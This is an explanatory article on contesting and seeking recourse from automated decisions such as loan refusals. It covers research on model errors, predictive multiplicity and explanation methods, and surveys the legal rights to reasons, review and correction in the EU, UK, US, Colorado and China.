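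A bank that expects people to follow advice can also change its threshold in advance. If everyone within 3 points of the threshold will take the advice, the bank can raise the threshold from 40 to 43. People who now score at least 40 can still get a loan, but those below 43 have to raise their scores first. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if nobody really improves, the lowest achievable error rate stays the same, so recourse only adds effort. If people do improve, errors can fall, because the same people get loans but are more likely to repay. Both proofs assume that the decision-maker can choose a model that exactly cancels the effect of the advice, as the bank does here by raising the threshold.

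Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is unsuitable for wide use unless it is beneficial nearly all the time. This strict test is based only on accuracy and gives no weight to an applicant's interest in having some way to get a loan. They acknowledge that their conclusion might change if applicants and lenders valued outcomes differently. Their results are stronger evidence against advice that only gets applicants to the approval threshold than against telling people how to become more likely to repay.

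### Promises to honour advice

The applicant who reached 40 could have avoided a second refusal if the bank had promised to keep to its original terms. *GAM Coach* (2023) presents a tool that produces a "recourse receipt". The idea builds on an earlier proposal for a contract guaranteeing approval to anyone who completes the listed changes. The receipt is a text file containing the date, the applicant's original data, the chosen plans and a hash of the model's weights, a short code that identifies the exact version. The bank can use a private cryptographic key to check that nobody has forged the receipt. The receipt can prove what the bank advised, but the bank has to honour that advice only if a contract or law requires it.

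A bank might have its own reasons to keep a promise to approve applicants who follow its advice. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) analyses a decision-maker that commits to a rule before learning about an applicant. In the model, approving someone who has followed the advice is at least as profitable as refusing them. Refusing people who haven't followed it is harder to commit to, because some of them would be profitable too. If applicants expect the bank to approve them anyway, they have less reason to follow the advice. These incentives could change if the economy worsened between the advice and the new application.

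The cost of honouring advice depends mainly on whether people improved. Suppose 1,000 people return to the invented bank with receipts for a score of 40. If they became as reliable as others at that score, about 120 will default, the rate the bank originally accepted. If their ability to repay never changed, about 150 will. The bank then has to absorb the losses from the 30 extra defaults or charge other borrowers more. A guarantee therefore gives the bank a reason to recommend real improvements, and makes it pay for bad advice that would otherwise cost only the applicant.

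The bank could limit its risk by putting an expiry date on each receipt, like the deadline in the refusal letter that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose. The date would have to allow enough time for the recommended action, or the guarantee would be useless to anyone advised to spend another eighteen months in the same job. A decision-maker with limited places would also have to reserve some for people who return with receipts. If a university with 100 places promises places to 30 refused applicants if they improve, and all 30 succeed in the same year, it has 70 left for everyone else.

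## Contesting: what shows that a decision was wrong

A receipt for the bank's advice helps an applicant who accepted the refusal and followed that advice. An applicant who thinks the refusal was a mistake has to show what the mistake was, and the bank can always reply that it followed its policy. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore judge the decision by the bank's own commitments: its aim of lending to people who will repay, and the amount of risk it has chosen to accept.

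### Wrong about the person, or wrong given the features

If an applicant would repay, a refusal is wrong about the person. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision normatively contestable. The bank can't know this in advance, so it goes by features. A decision is correct given the features if it follows the rule

d(x) = approve if p(x) > τ, otherwise refuse

Here x stands for the applicant's true features, p(x) for the real chance that someone with those features repays, and τ for the threshold the bank has chosen. The invented bank accepts at most 12 defaults in 100, so its τ is just under 0.88. But the bank has only a model's estimate of the chance, p̂, and the features on file, x̃. Its actual decision is

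d̂(x̃) = approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise refuse

The decision is wrong given the features, or epistemically contestable, if d̂(x̃) differs from d(x). Either the model or the file can cause this.

Neither kind of error implies the other. If the invented applicant's file is accurate and the model's predictions are accurate for people who score 37, the refusal is correct given the features, even though 85 of every 100 people refused at that score would have repaid. If one of the missed payments isn't the applicant's, the true score is 40 and the refusal is wrong given the features, even though it is the right outcome for the 12 in 100 applicants with that score who would default.

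Two weaker faults concern people who resemble the applicant. The model may make a wrong decision about one of them, or a wrong estimate that doesn't affect any decision.

| What is wrong | In symbols | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision misjudges the person | d̂(x̃) ≠ the true outcome | Facts the model left out, though rarely with certainty |
| The decision misjudges what the features justify | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
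| A decision about someone similar is wrong | d̂(x′) ≠ d(x′) for some x′ near x̃ | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| An estimate for someone similar is wrong | p̂(x′) ≠ p(x′) for some x′ near x̃ | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

This framework takes the decision-maker's aims as given, so it doesn't cover a student's complaint that a school shouldn't punish the use of AI in exams, or a borrower's complaint that a bank's threshold is too strict.

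### From an explanation to an objection

Many researchers expect explanations to supply the evidence for contesting a decision. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) traced this hope to an assumption people rarely state, which is that intuition can turn a description of a model into a judgement about it. Applied to a single refusal, the argument runs:

1. An explanation tells people which features the model relies on, and in which direction.
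2. People know enough about the subject to notice when such a relationship makes no sense.
3. A relationship that makes no sense is a sign that the model is mistaken.
4. A decision-maker should reverse a decision that comes from a mistaken model.

People can sometimes spot a bad model by intuition. Selbst and Barocas describe one that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma monitored their breathing, came to hospital earlier and got faster treatment. But anyone who knew a little about asthma could see that it doesn't protect people from pneumonia. If the model had linked skin cancer to a lower risk, even a doctor might not have known how to interpret it.

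People are also quick to invent reasons. Another model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs, and the obvious explanation is that wolves live in snowier places. While writing about this example, Selbst and Barocas found they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. The explanation would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped. They add that machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns nobody expected, so a strange relationship may still be sound. They recommend that developers document why they built a model as they did. This would help outsiders judge the model, but might not help them judge whether a particular person should have been refused.

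Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even a correct intuition doesn't justify reversing the decision. They consider three common rules of thumb and match each with a type of explanation:

- People with nearly identical features should get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation can conflict with this rule by describing someone very similar whom the model would approve.
- More of a good thing shouldn't hurt. LIME, which fits a simple model around the applicant's case, can reveal that a higher income lowers the estimate.
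- Some facts are enough to settle a case. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer to similar people. At the invented bank, an income of at most 40,000, at most four years in the job and at least three missed payments guarantee a refusal. Someone might object that four years in a job should be enough for a loan.

All three rules have exceptions. A lender can rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income may come with irregular cash flow. But the researchers prove that when the rule does apply, the conflict shows, under certain conditions, that there is an error somewhere near the applicant, though not necessarily in the applicant's own decision.

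Their counterexample uses a single feature, x, that runs from 0 to 1 and equals the real chance of repayment. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5, but for values of x below 0.5 its model estimates twice the real chance. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while someone at 0.26 would get an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. The applicant can fairly complain that such similar people should get the same decision. But both real chances are below 0.5, so the lender should refuse them both, and its mistake is approving the other person.

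The researchers found a similar conflict in the German credit data. Their model refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money helped. The model was probably wrong about one of the two loans, but the mistake could have been approving the larger one. The researchers had let the model, a decision tree, grow without limit, and it classified 68 percent of test cases correctly. Since 70 percent of the people in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have been right more often. This low accuracy is a good reason to stop using the model, but it doesn't settle whether this applicant should get a loan.

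Most models make errors somewhere, so if a nearby error were enough to overturn a decision, almost anyone could overturn theirs. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, also think explanations produced after the fact are of very little value to policymakers who want transparency. Where appropriate, they would rather use models that people can understand directly, even though these may be less accurate. With a formula as short as the invented bank's, an applicant can at least check the sum, though a correct sum doesn't show that a missed payment should take 3 points off the score.

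### Mistakes in the file

An applicant has a much stronger case if the bank used false information and the correct information would have changed the result. Suppose one of the three missed payments on the applicant's record belongs to someone with the same name. Without that payment, the score would be 40, and the bank's rule would require it to approve the loan.

The argument depends on the assumption that the model makes the right decision when it has the correct feature values. As Freiesleben and colleagues point out, a lender can hardly deny this without casting doubt on the model it uses for everyone. The applicant also has to prove the true value, and correcting it has to change the decision. For someone who scores 33, removing a namesake's missed payment would raise the score only to 36, which is still a refusal. Some features also have no single true value. A self-employed person's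 monthly income can vary so much that the dispute becomes about which months to count.

Finding the mistake is the hard part, because people usually know only the information they entered themselves. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage on the grounds that her debts are too high for her income. The bank may have made a clerical error, used old figures or calculated her debt-to-income ratio with the wrong formula. If it tells her that a ratio below a certain level would have led to approval, she can work out that hers is already below it. But the bank may have many such counterfactuals to choose from, and the one it gives her may not mention the ratio. Selbst and Barocas noticed that Wachter and colleagues' example of contesting a decision with a counterfactual also involved inaccurate or missing data.

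Advice about recourse is even less likely to reveal the namesake's missed payment. A recourse tool would leave out missed payments because the applicant can't undo them, so the letter would recommend getting a raise or staying in the job longer. Huang and Grote make the same point about discrimination, which mostly involves features that people can't easily change, such as race, gender and age. Some features can still be useful for both contesting and recourse, such as income when a bank fails to record a raise.

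Huang and Grote propose fixing data errors by showing people their records and asking them whether the information is correct and up to date. The bank can then rerun the application with any corrections. This should catch a clerical error or an old figure in Aisha's file. To catch a wrong formula, the bank would also have to show her the ratio it calculated, so that she could compare it with her own.

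### When equally good models disagree

A decision based on an accurate file can still depend on chance. Developers make many choices that the data doesn't settle, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. This is called predictive multiplicity, and a collection of such models is called a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

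Freiesleben and colleagues measure the disagreement about one person with

θ̂ = min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

Suppose the invented bank trains 100 equally good models, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. If approval is correct given the features, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. The estimated lower bound on the chance of error for this applicant is therefore 30 percent. This estimate depends on the file being accurate and on the bank having drawn the models at random from those its usual process could produce. With a limited number of models, the estimate tends to be slightly too low.

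This is a lower bound on the chance that a model drawn at random would misjudge the applicant, not on the chance that this particular refusal is wrong. The result would also be 30 percent if 70 models approved the applicant and 30 refused, although the case against the refusal would be much stronger. A bank should therefore report both the share of models that approved and the share that refused. The spread of the estimates also matters. If they all fall between 0.87 and 0.89, the applicant is a borderline case. If some are near 0.6 and others near 0.95, the bank knows very little about this person.

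Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the bank can't claim its model is closer to the truth than the others without further evidence, because they all came from the same process and data and performed equally well. The bank therefore can't dismiss the other models just because it never deployed them. It may have chosen its model because it was fairer or easier to understand, but neither quality makes the model more accurate about this applicant.

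A better defence is that the bank applies one rule to everyone. If it dropped that rule only for people who complained, it would favour those with the time and confidence to do so. But the bank could avoid this by checking every refusal for disagreement between the models. In the example, most of the models also refuse the loan, so the disagreement seems a good reason to review the case, but not to approve the loan automatically. If 95 of the 100 models had approved the loan, the refusal would be hard to defend.

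How often models disagree depends on how researchers count. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, use the same formula and call the result a conflict ratio. They counted every person for whom even one model disagreed. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, that was 48 percent of people when they compared 500 decision trees. It was 52 percent when they used an exhaustive search, which found more than two million trees.

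The results also depend on which models count as equally good. In one experiment on employment data, the best model was right 77.6 percent of the time, and Frohnapfel and colleagues included any model within 10 percentage points of that. That range is broad enough to include a model that is right only 68 percent of the time, and a lender could reasonably ignore such a model's dissent. The set can also be too narrow. The researchers missed much of the disagreement when they varied only the models' settings and trained them all on the same data. Training each model on a different random sample of the data worked better, and in a test where the researchers knew the right answer, 200 such models came close to it.

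Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, report less disagreement between models. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending, and built a dataset of more than 17,500 releases to train and test new models. Many similarly accurate models agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case. Their measure is based on how often two models agree about the same person. If 499 of 500 models agree about someone, two models drawn at random agree 99.6 percent of the time, but a count of people about whom any models disagree would still include that person.

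*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that models disagree most near the threshold and that this disagreement disproportionately affects people from minority groups. Ignoring the disagreement would therefore make decisions more arbitrary for some groups than for others.

Decision-makers can respond to conflicting predictions in several ways. Frohnapfel and colleagues want a person to look at cases with a high conflict ratio. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that in medicine, more accurate models disagreed less, and that combining models and letting them abstain also reduced conflicting predictions. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk level that any of the models assigns. This settles every conflict in the prisoner's favour, but adding models can lower the result and never raise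 it, so someone has to choose the set of models in advance.

In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue that widespread disagreement between models means the models need improvement. If two models disagree substantially about many people, their method finds a large group for which the models predict different average outcomes. Data on what happened to that group proves at least one of the models wrong, and the developer corrects it. Each correction makes a model more accurate, so after a limited number of rounds the two agree about almost everyone.

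The method guarantees that the models agree, but not that they are correct, and it requires data on how people in the disputed group turned out. A bank may lack this data because it has no repayment records for people it refused. Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, who belongs to the 1 percent about whom the models still disagree. They suggest that because there are so few people like him, the decision-maker can send each case to a panel of experts or use the more favourable prediction.

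### Evidence the model never saw

Sometimes the file is accurate, the models agree and the decision is still wrong because an important fact was never among the features. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student whose professor accuses her of cheating. She produces drafts, handwritten notes and a version history of the text. They call such facts overruling evidence if adding them moves the chance to the other side of the threshold:

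Pr(cheated | features) > τ, but Pr(cheated | features and new evidence) ≤ τ

Suppose the school fails students who are more than 90 percent likely to have cheated, and a detection program correctly gives this student a 95 percent chance of having cheated, or odds of 19 to 1. Suppose that, among students with the same result, honest students are ten times as likely as cheats to have drafts like hers. Her drafts then lower the odds to 1.9 to 1, or about 66 percent. The school should withdraw the penalty under its own rule, even though the program worked properly and she might still have cheated.

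The argument for listening to her relies on the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that, with the best possible predictions, extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. When mistakes are simply counted, this result holds only for a decision threshold of 0.5.

The principle still holds, but following it won't always mean fewer mistakes. Suppose the invented bank approves 100 people, of whom 90 will repay. New evidence divides them into 50 who will all repay and 50 of whom 40 will. The bank now refuses the second group because their 0.8 chance of repaying is below its threshold of 0.88. Its mistakes rise from 10 defaults to 40 wrongful refusals. But that threshold implies that one default is as bad for the bank as wrongly refusing about seven people who would repay, so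 by its own standard the bank is better off.

In practice, probably nobody will know that honest students are ten times as likely to have drafts. The model can't provide this figure because its developers never trained it on drafts, so the student has to persuade the professor that drafts matter. Freiesleben and colleagues expect a negotiation, and think the decision-maker has most reason to listen when the model performs poorly or its prediction about the person is very uncertain. A careful reviewer would also remember that people submit only evidence that helps them, and that drafts written after the accusation are weak evidence.

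An explanation can help people work out which evidence to look for. If the hospital tells Yaojun, the vegan patient with too much iron, that it rated him as high risk for fatigue because of his diet, he can reply with his diagnosis. Huang and Grote call this a failure to generalise, because a pattern that holds for most vegans doesn't hold for him. But to make this argument, he has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected, and why his condition makes him an exception. A patient who didn't know this could have the same diagnosis on file and never mention it.

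### Enough for a review, enough for a reversal

An affected person rarely has conclusive proof at the start, so Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, and the decision-maker must then investigate. It meets the overturn standard if it is strong enough to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote define contestability by the triggering standard and leave the law or practice in each field to determine how much evidence is enough.

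The invented applicant could trigger a review by pointing out that one missed payment was on an account they never held. To overturn the refusal, they might need a letter from the creditor confirming whose account it was. Disagreement among 30 of 100 models seems enough for a review but not for a reversal. A counterfactual that only looks odd is weaker still, because accepting it as grounds would let almost anyone demand a review. A low standard for triggering a review matters most when the decision-maker holds the evidence, such as when only the bank can look up the account.

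A discriminatory decision, however, can be wrong even if it is accurate. A model that uses race might predict repayment better than one that doesn't, so its decisions could be correct given the features. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections aside, but Huang and Grote include them. A counterfactual can then be enough to show that a decision was wrong. A model would have accepted Kenji, the imagined job applicant, if he had been white, so he doesn't need to show that it misjudged his ability.

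Most cases need more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and whose results on a personality test led employers to reject him for low-skilled service jobs. It would help him to know that a better result would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his illness caused the result and that it had little bearing on the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs showing that the illness hadn't affected his performance. Another applicant with the same illness, who would also have got an interview with a better result, might lack such reports and therefore have no case.

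A test that changes only race can miss discrimination through other features, such as a postcode in a segregated city. If the decision changes for one person, that doesn't prove that the model treats a whole group unfairly. A model can also discriminate against one person even when its results for two groups are similar.

### Questions put to the model, and what they cost

People can find more of this evidence themselves if they can test the model with different inputs. With what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access, an affected person submits a limited number of alternative feature values and receives the model's estimate for each. The invented applicant could enter two missed payments instead of three to learn whether the disputed payment changed the result. If it didn't, they wouldn't need to trace the account.

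Under Huang and Grote's similar proposal, Behm could ask whether a better personality result would have changed the decision, and then whether a different race would have. This takes some control away from the decision-maker, which might otherwise give only the explanations that suit it, a practice called explanation hacking. If the number of questions is limited, people could start with the most likely error or spread their questions across personal, behavioural and financial features.

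Many people won't know which facts could help them contest a decision. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows every detail of their own life but not which one matters. Behm knew his diagnosis but may not have realised that it was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote suggest publishing a summary of the features that usually matter most, and providing case workers who know the law, the subject and earlier disputes. A case worker employed by the bank would have divided loyalties, so independence would matter as much as expertise.

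The more useful the answers are, the more they reveal. If the invented bank replied with exact scores, an applicant could learn the whole formula from four of them:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| The features on file | 37 |
| Income higher by 1,000 | 38 |
| One more year in the job | 39 |
| One missed payment fewer | 40 |

A yes-or-no answer would reveal less and still show whether a correction mattered. Applicants could also pool the answers they receive to copy a more complicated model.

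Privacy is another reason for a limit. Huang and Grote cite research showing that people can use counterfactuals to reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information, and the methods that protect against these risks work only if the number of questions is limited. Under a strict limit, though, some people will run out of questions before they find the error. The limit should depend on what is at stake, so someone facing prison should presumably get more questions than someone refused a store card.

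The risk of gaming is a weaker objection to contestation than to publishing a rule in advance. Someone who claims to have missed only two payments still has to prove it, and learning that two would have been acceptable doesn't change their record. But what they learn could help them game a later application. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people find such manipulation easier, so it could deepen existing inequalities.

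Decision-makers would also have to pay for the extra models, the question service and the staff to read the evidence people send in. Storing a few hundred alternative models may be manageable, as the experiments by Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest, but reading evidence takes time in every case. Critics of a right to explanation ask why software should have to meet a standard that human loan officers never did. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that people can't use a right to contest without this information, and that a decision-maker unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. Huang and Grote accept that cost, privacy and efficiency may sometimes outweigh their proposals, but don't specify when. Neither paper measures these costs.

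The objections are weakest against showing people their own records. If a bank shows an applicant three missed payments with dates and account numbers, the applicant can spot any that belong to someone with the same name without querying the model. The bank can do this without revealing its formula or anyone else's data.

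## Legal rights to reasons, review and correction

The invented bank could easily show the applicant the dates and account numbers of the three missed payments, but whether it has to depends on the law. A legal right to challenge a decision can include three separate claims. A claim to reasons obliges the decision-maker to explain the decision, a claim to review obliges it to look at the decision again, and a claim to a remedy obliges it to correct a record, reverse the decision or pay compensation.

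A loan applicant whose file contains a missed payment by someone with the same name needs reasons, a review and a remedy. Without reasons, the applicant may never find out about the payment. Without a review, nobody has to read the creditor's letter about it, and without a remedy, the bank can read the letter and still refuse the loan.

Most laws grant some of the rights to reasons, review and correction but not others. They also differ in which decisions they cover and who can enforce them. The Colorado and California rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

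| Law | Decisions covered | Reasons | Review | Remedy and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Software alone decides, with serious effects | How the system used the person's data | By a human, if the company relies on a contract or consent | Correction, compensation; regulators and private lawsuits |
| UK data protection law | Software alone decides, with serious effects | Information about the decision | By a human | Correction, compensation; regulator and private lawsuits |
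| US federal credit law | Credit refusals, whether or not software is involved | Specific main reasons | None by the lender | Correction of credit reports, damages; regulators and private lawsuits |
| Colorado | Software materially influences the decision | The software's role and, on request, the data used | By a human, where commercially reasonable | Correction of facts but not scores; attorney general only |
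| California | Software replaces human judgement | How the system produced its output | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | Regulators |
| China | Software decides, with a major effect | An explanation | Right to refuse a decision by software alone | Correction; regulators and private lawsuits |

### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

In 1978, France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involve assessing human behaviour. EU lawmakers turned the idea into a general right in 1995 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). That right is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

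Article 22 covers a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The invented bank's refusal is therefore covered, unless an employee takes a real part in the decision.

A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody objects. The European Commission later tried to change that reading, but in October 2026 Rijo still described Article 22 as restricting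 these decisions.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles of the GDPR add rights to have inaccurate data corrected and to claim compensation for damage. Companies normally have a month to answer a request. People can complain to a regulator without paying a lawyer, or go to court themselves.

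Nearly all the special protection applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The authorities' 2017 guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review", so an employee who approves every score doesn't take the decision out of Article 22. It is less clear whether the review is meaningful when an employee spends a minute on each file and overrules the software once in two hundred cases. The applicant can't tell from a refusal letter how the file was reviewed, and the company can truthfully write that a person made the decision.

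### When one company scores and another decides

In the SCHUFA case, C-634/21, a lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about them. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data it held and demanded that it erase entries they considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the features and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

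The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If only the lender's decision counted, the lender might have to give the applicant an explanation that only the credit bureau could provide, and the bureau would have no duty to provide it. The Court left it to the German courts to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for scoring.

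The ruling brought credit bureaus under Article 22, but only where their customers rely heavily on the scores. A bank that refuses everyone below a fixed bureau score clearly does. If the score is one of twenty features in the bank's own model, heavy reliance is less obvious, and the applicant is unlikely to find out how much weight the score had.

### What a usable explanation must contain

The GDPR also gives people a right to access their data. Under Article 15(1)(h), this includes "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the significance and likely consequences of those decisions. For years it was unclear how much a company had to disclose.

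On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on what counts as a proper explanation of an automated credit check. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer too great a risk. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained the check properly, but the authority responsible for enforcing that decision refused to act. The customer went back to court, and the Austrian judges referred the question to the Court of Justice.

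The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

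A usable letter to the invented applicant could be short. It would list the recorded income of 38,000, 4 years in the job and 3 missed payments, and state that the missed payments lowered the score by 9 points and that two instead of three would have brought it to the required 40. An applicant who had actually missed only two payments would then know what to dispute.

The Court did not settle which differences a company has to mention, so explanation hacking is still possible. But the company must describe the principles it actually applied, so the applicant has a good argument against a letter that mentions only income, which is just one part of the formula.

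Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming trade secrecy either. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a secret, it has to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. An Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and, as Rijo reports, gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

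### Decisions that people make with software's help

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions, whether or not they were fully automated. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes many systems for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

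The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act would cover a bank's refusal even if an employee made the decision, relying on a high-risk model's score. But Article 86 gives the person a right only to reasons, not to a review or a different decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same explanation. The Act also takes effect in stages, so a person can use the right only once the rules for that kind of system apply.

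The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, gives people who work through apps stronger protection, including rights to reasons, review and correction. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and, if the worker asks for a review, reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. However, a directive generally binds companies only through national law, so a worker's position depends on what their country has enacted.

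### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions concerns the kind of account suspension the directive addresses. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed a complaint with the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority investigated and the CNIL assisted.

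According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 drivers complained, and the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated a driver's account when they flagged suspected fraud. Low customer ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation. The kinds of fraud involved included taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

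The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions. Drivers couldn't earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked, so the effect was significant enough for Article 22. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. It fined the company 824,990,000 euros in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and made public on 21 August. By then, Uber had stopped the violations.

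Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. The company calls the fine disproportionate, partly because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It also argues that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that they never became permanent without human review, and that drivers can dispute them.

The 126 figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it doesn't show how many people the software suspended. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, notes that the authority has not published a total either. Brief suspensions may be a reason for a smaller fine, but a driver who lives on each week's fares could reasonably call even a few days without work significant.

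The parties also disagree about the facts. The authority found that software sometimes permanently deactivated drivers for low ratings. Sterling reports that Uber said it had never automated permanent deactivations, but Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports that Uber said it no longer made them through automated systems alone. Internal records from the period should help settle this on appeal.

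The GDPR caps such fines at 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover. This one was about 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 turnover of about 44.5 billion euros. The same group of drivers had prompted two other fines, one of 10 million euros in 2023 for poor information and one of 290 million euros in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States. A regulator's fine does not compensate the drivers, who would have to claim damages separately. A Swiss digital rights group is preparing a class action.

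### Britain and China

Britain started from the same Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new articles from 5 February 2026. Companies may now make significant decisions by software alone without having to qualify for an exception, unless they use sensitive data. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

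After a refusal, a British applicant can therefore ask for much the same things as an applicant in the EU. The main change is in the grounds for objecting. The Dutch authority could fine Uber because the automated decisions were unlawful from the start, whether or not a driver had asked for a review. In Britain, a company that provides all the safeguards can usually automate the decision, so a complaint has to show that a safeguard was missing or didn't work.

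Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can reject it if it was made solely by software. The right to reject depends on the word "solely", as it does in Europe, so a company may be able to avoid it by adding a human to the process. The article also forbids unreasonable differences in prices and other terms. Elsewhere, the law lets people have wrong data corrected and sue if a company denies a request to exercise their rights.

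### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies whether a person or a program refuses a loan. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, and an applicant who is refused is entitled to the specific reasons. Under the regulation that implements the act, "you failed to reach a qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason, so a lender that relies on a score has to name the features that mattered most.

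But under the official commentary, a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a feature counted against someone, which is why lists of reason codes can be so vague. The bank could list missed payments as a reason without telling the invented applicant that it had counted three.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that refuses credit because of a credit report to name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete information that is wrong or that it can't verify.

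Together the two acts give the applicant a good chance of finding and removing a namesake's missed payment, if the record came from a bureau. But they don't require the bank to reopen the application, so the applicant has to apply again, perhaps after the house or car has been sold to someone else. People can sue under both acts for at least some violations without waiting for a regulator. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case, on top of compensation for actual losses.

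### Colorado's new law

Americans who are refused something other than credit often have no general right to reasons. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, was approved on 14 May 2026 and covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law applies even if a human makes the final choice.

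Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must describe the decision in plain language and explain the software's role in it. On request, it must identify the system, its developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied this information. The person can ask for instructions on correcting factual errors. They can also ask for human review and reconsideration, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

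The law requires the reviewer to have the training and authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer may not simply default to that output. These requirements are more specific than the GDPR's phrase "human intervention", but the law's wording on commercial reasonableness could exclude many of the people who need a review.

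The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The invented applicant could ask the bank to remove the namesake's missed payment, but not to change their score from 37 to 40. To get a new decision, they would also have to ask for reconsideration.

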